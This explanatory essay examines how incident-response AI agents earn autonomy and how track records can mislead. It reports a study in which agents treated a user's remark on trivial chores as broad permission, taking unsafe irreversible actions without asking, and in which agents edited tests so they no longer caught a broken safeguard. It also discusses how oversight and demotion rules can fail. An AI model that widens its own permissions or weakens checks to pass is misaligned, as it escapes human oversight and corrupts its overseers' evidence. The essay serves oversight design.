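Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers trust the same runbook, because they may miss the same errors. If each missed 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, both would miss only 4%. Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards at once, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup.

A simple version of their standard calculation splits each reviewer's misses into a shared part and a separate part. If p is the chance that one reviewer misses an error, and β is the fraction of those misses that come from the shared cause, then

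P(all n reviewers miss it) = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

If each reviewer misses 20% of errors (p) and half of those misses are common to all reviewers (β), 11% of errors get past two reviewers and 10.1% get past three. However many such reviewers the organisation adds, at least 10% of errors will get past them all. Adding one reviewer who works from the deployment log instead of the runbook would help more than adding several who have read the same runbook page.

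The same applies to a panel of AI reviewers. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents can agree because they share a false assumption. They recommend combining different kinds of checks and assigning one agent to look for counterevidence.

### Failures that never reach the record

An organisation can also overrate an agent because nobody learns how some of its cases turned out. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the main example from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court if released. Similarly, when an agent restarts a service, nobody finds out what a rollback would have done.

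*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z × Y*

For an incident agent, let Y* be 1 if the diagnosis was wrong and Z be 1 if someone checked it well enough to tell. The log contains only Y, so an unchecked error appears as 0, just like a correct diagnosis. In the example with 100 incidents, 30 diagnoses were wrong, but the log records only 3 errors.

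The choice of incidents can also distort the record. Suppose engineers give the agent 60 straightforward incidents and keep 40 difficult ones for themselves. The agent diagnoses 57 of its 60 correctly, or 95%, but would have diagnosed only 16 of the other 40 correctly. If the organisation then gives it all 100, its success rate falls to 73%.

An analyst could try to adjust for the difference using recorded facts such as severity. But an engineer may have kept a case for a reason nobody wrote down, such as a doubt about that morning's release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments often fail even without such hidden information. They propose filling some of the gaps with decisions on which experts consistently agree.

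*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations that varied how far the experts shared a bias. The method beat the alternatives in every case except its identified failure mode. For incidents, agreement among engineers who learned from the same faulty runbook would be a poor substitute for a real outcome. A random audit is safer because it gives every kind of incident, including routine ones, some chance of being checked thoroughly.

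Jarmak recommends attaching late outcomes to the original decision, because otherwise a failure that appears after the review period counts as a success. The record should also include proposals that people rejected or let expire, because counting only completed actions leaves out the agent's worst suggestions and makes it look better.

These gaps matter more once people stop reviewing a type of work. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes the decision to stop as one that stands "until something tells you otherwise". If unchecked errors never enter the log, the only warning may be a serious outage.

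### A record of a different system

A track record describes a particular combination of model, instructions, software and reviewers. Jarmak argues that changing any of these reopens the question the record was meant to settle. Zhao and colleagues likewise want organisations to revoke a promotion when the evidence, the tools or the operating conditions change materially.

A running average can hide a recent drop in an agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent was right in 950 of 1,000 incidents before a database migration and in only 60 of the 100 since. Its overall success rate has fallen only from 95% to about 92%, although it now gets four incidents in ten wrong. Starting a new count after each major change would reveal the drop.

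Agrawal and Babu acknowledge that their system can detect that a playbook has become unsuitable only by a drop in new cases that support it. That drop may never occur if an agent keeps following the playbook and adding to its support.

### Permission that spreads through memory

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's own notes can lead it to treat permission for a trivial task as permission for a serious one. Most promotion rules, however, assume that an agent's permission changes only when the organisation changes it.

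Liang and colleagues gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent saved a note about the exchange. In a new session, the agent received the note and one of 200 high-stakes tasks, half in coding and half in everyday life. Each task contained a reason to consult the user, and the instructions told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions. They counted an action as unsafe if the agent went ahead without asking.

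In a separate experiment, agents correctly repaired ten out-of-date software tests and kept notes on the procedure. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the safeguard it tested was broken. The last two columns show how often the agents changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Unsafe actions, transcript of the chore | Unsafe actions, own note | Fault hidden, no memory | Fault hidden, own notes |
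|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Average | 2.3% | 16% | 39% | 6% | 57% |

The unsafe-action figures average the coding and everyday tasks, and the bottom row averages the five models. Reading its own note barely affected Fable 5, which Liang and colleagues describe as the strongest model, while Sonnet 4.6 took an unsafe action in four out of five cases after reading its own.

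A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the permission the user had given. Reviewing the wording wouldn't solve the problem, because notes with a fairly narrow scope still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but they still raised its rate of unsafe actions.

These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in real use. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose the problem and loaded the note in every session, whereas a deployed agent might never retrieve it.

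An organisation can limit this spread by enforcing permissions in software outside the model. Jarmak's policy approves service restarts in advance but requires fresh confirmation for every deletion, so a long run of successful restarts does not widen the agent's permissions. These controls also need testing. Jarmak audited a human-approval queue and found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation that the queue was supposed to enforce.

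The weakened tests also affect promotion if passing them counts towards the agent's track record, because the agent's memory has then changed both what it does and how the organisation scores it. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them would prevent its memory from affecting its score in this way.

### Recovery, correction and demotion

One defence of earned autonomy is that service recovery is a signal from outside the agent, whose memory can't make customers' payments go through. This is a good argument for some kinds of authority. For deciding whether an agent may restart a service unsupervised, recovery without side effects is close to the right measure.

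A record of successful recoveries is much weaker support for granting any power that depends on the diagnosis, such as changing code or rewriting a runbook. Li and colleagues found that an agent can repair an incident without fully explaining it. An organisation would learn more by tracking recurrence, because ten restarts for the same slowdown in two weeks would then look like one unsolved fault rather than ten successes.

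Human correction helps, but it is slow when reviewers share the store's mistakes. If reviewers catch a tenth of the remaining errors in each window, as in the earlier example, the agent would need about 17 more windows to cut its error rate from 30% to 5%. Jarmak describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people made decisions with AI advice. Measures that forced people to think before accepting an answer reduced overreliance where explanations had not, but they didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective measures least. In incident response, an engineer who thinks carefully may still reach the same wrong answer as the runbook.

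The organisation can also take autonomy away. Weber and Taneja's system automatically demotes an agent if its correction rate is too high or its inputs look too unfamiliar. The system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* demotes an agent for one category of incident when failures in that category pass a limit. These rules should work well against visible failures, such as restarts that begin to crash the service.

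They work badly against the errors in the circular example. The correction rate is only 3%, and the incidents look familiar because they closely match the store. Promotion also reduces the evidence for a later demotion. If engineers now inspect one case in ten and still miss nine errors in ten, the recorded correction rate falls on average from 3% to 0.3%, although the agent is no better. Blind audits therefore have to continue after promotion, at a rate that doesn't depend on how good the record looks. For irreversible or far-reaching actions, Jarmak would keep human approval permanently.

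### Whether anyone has documented a case

No study or company account cited here documents a deployed agent that gained authority because its own faulty records had inflated its score. The research literature describes few systems in which this could be observed. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, only the two with limited powers to make changes had reached L3 or above, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison of production outcomes.

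NeuBird, which sells an incident-response agent, may be another case. It says more actions run automatically the longer a company remains a customer, as "accuracy and guardrails are proven". That trend could reflect real improvement or a circular record, depending on who decides whether a diagnosis was accurate.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that circular promotion is rare, because a company would see high scores and few corrections whether or not a promotion was circular. To establish a case, an investigator would need the promotion decision, the scores behind it, and a new diagnosis of the same incidents by people who had not seen the agent's records.
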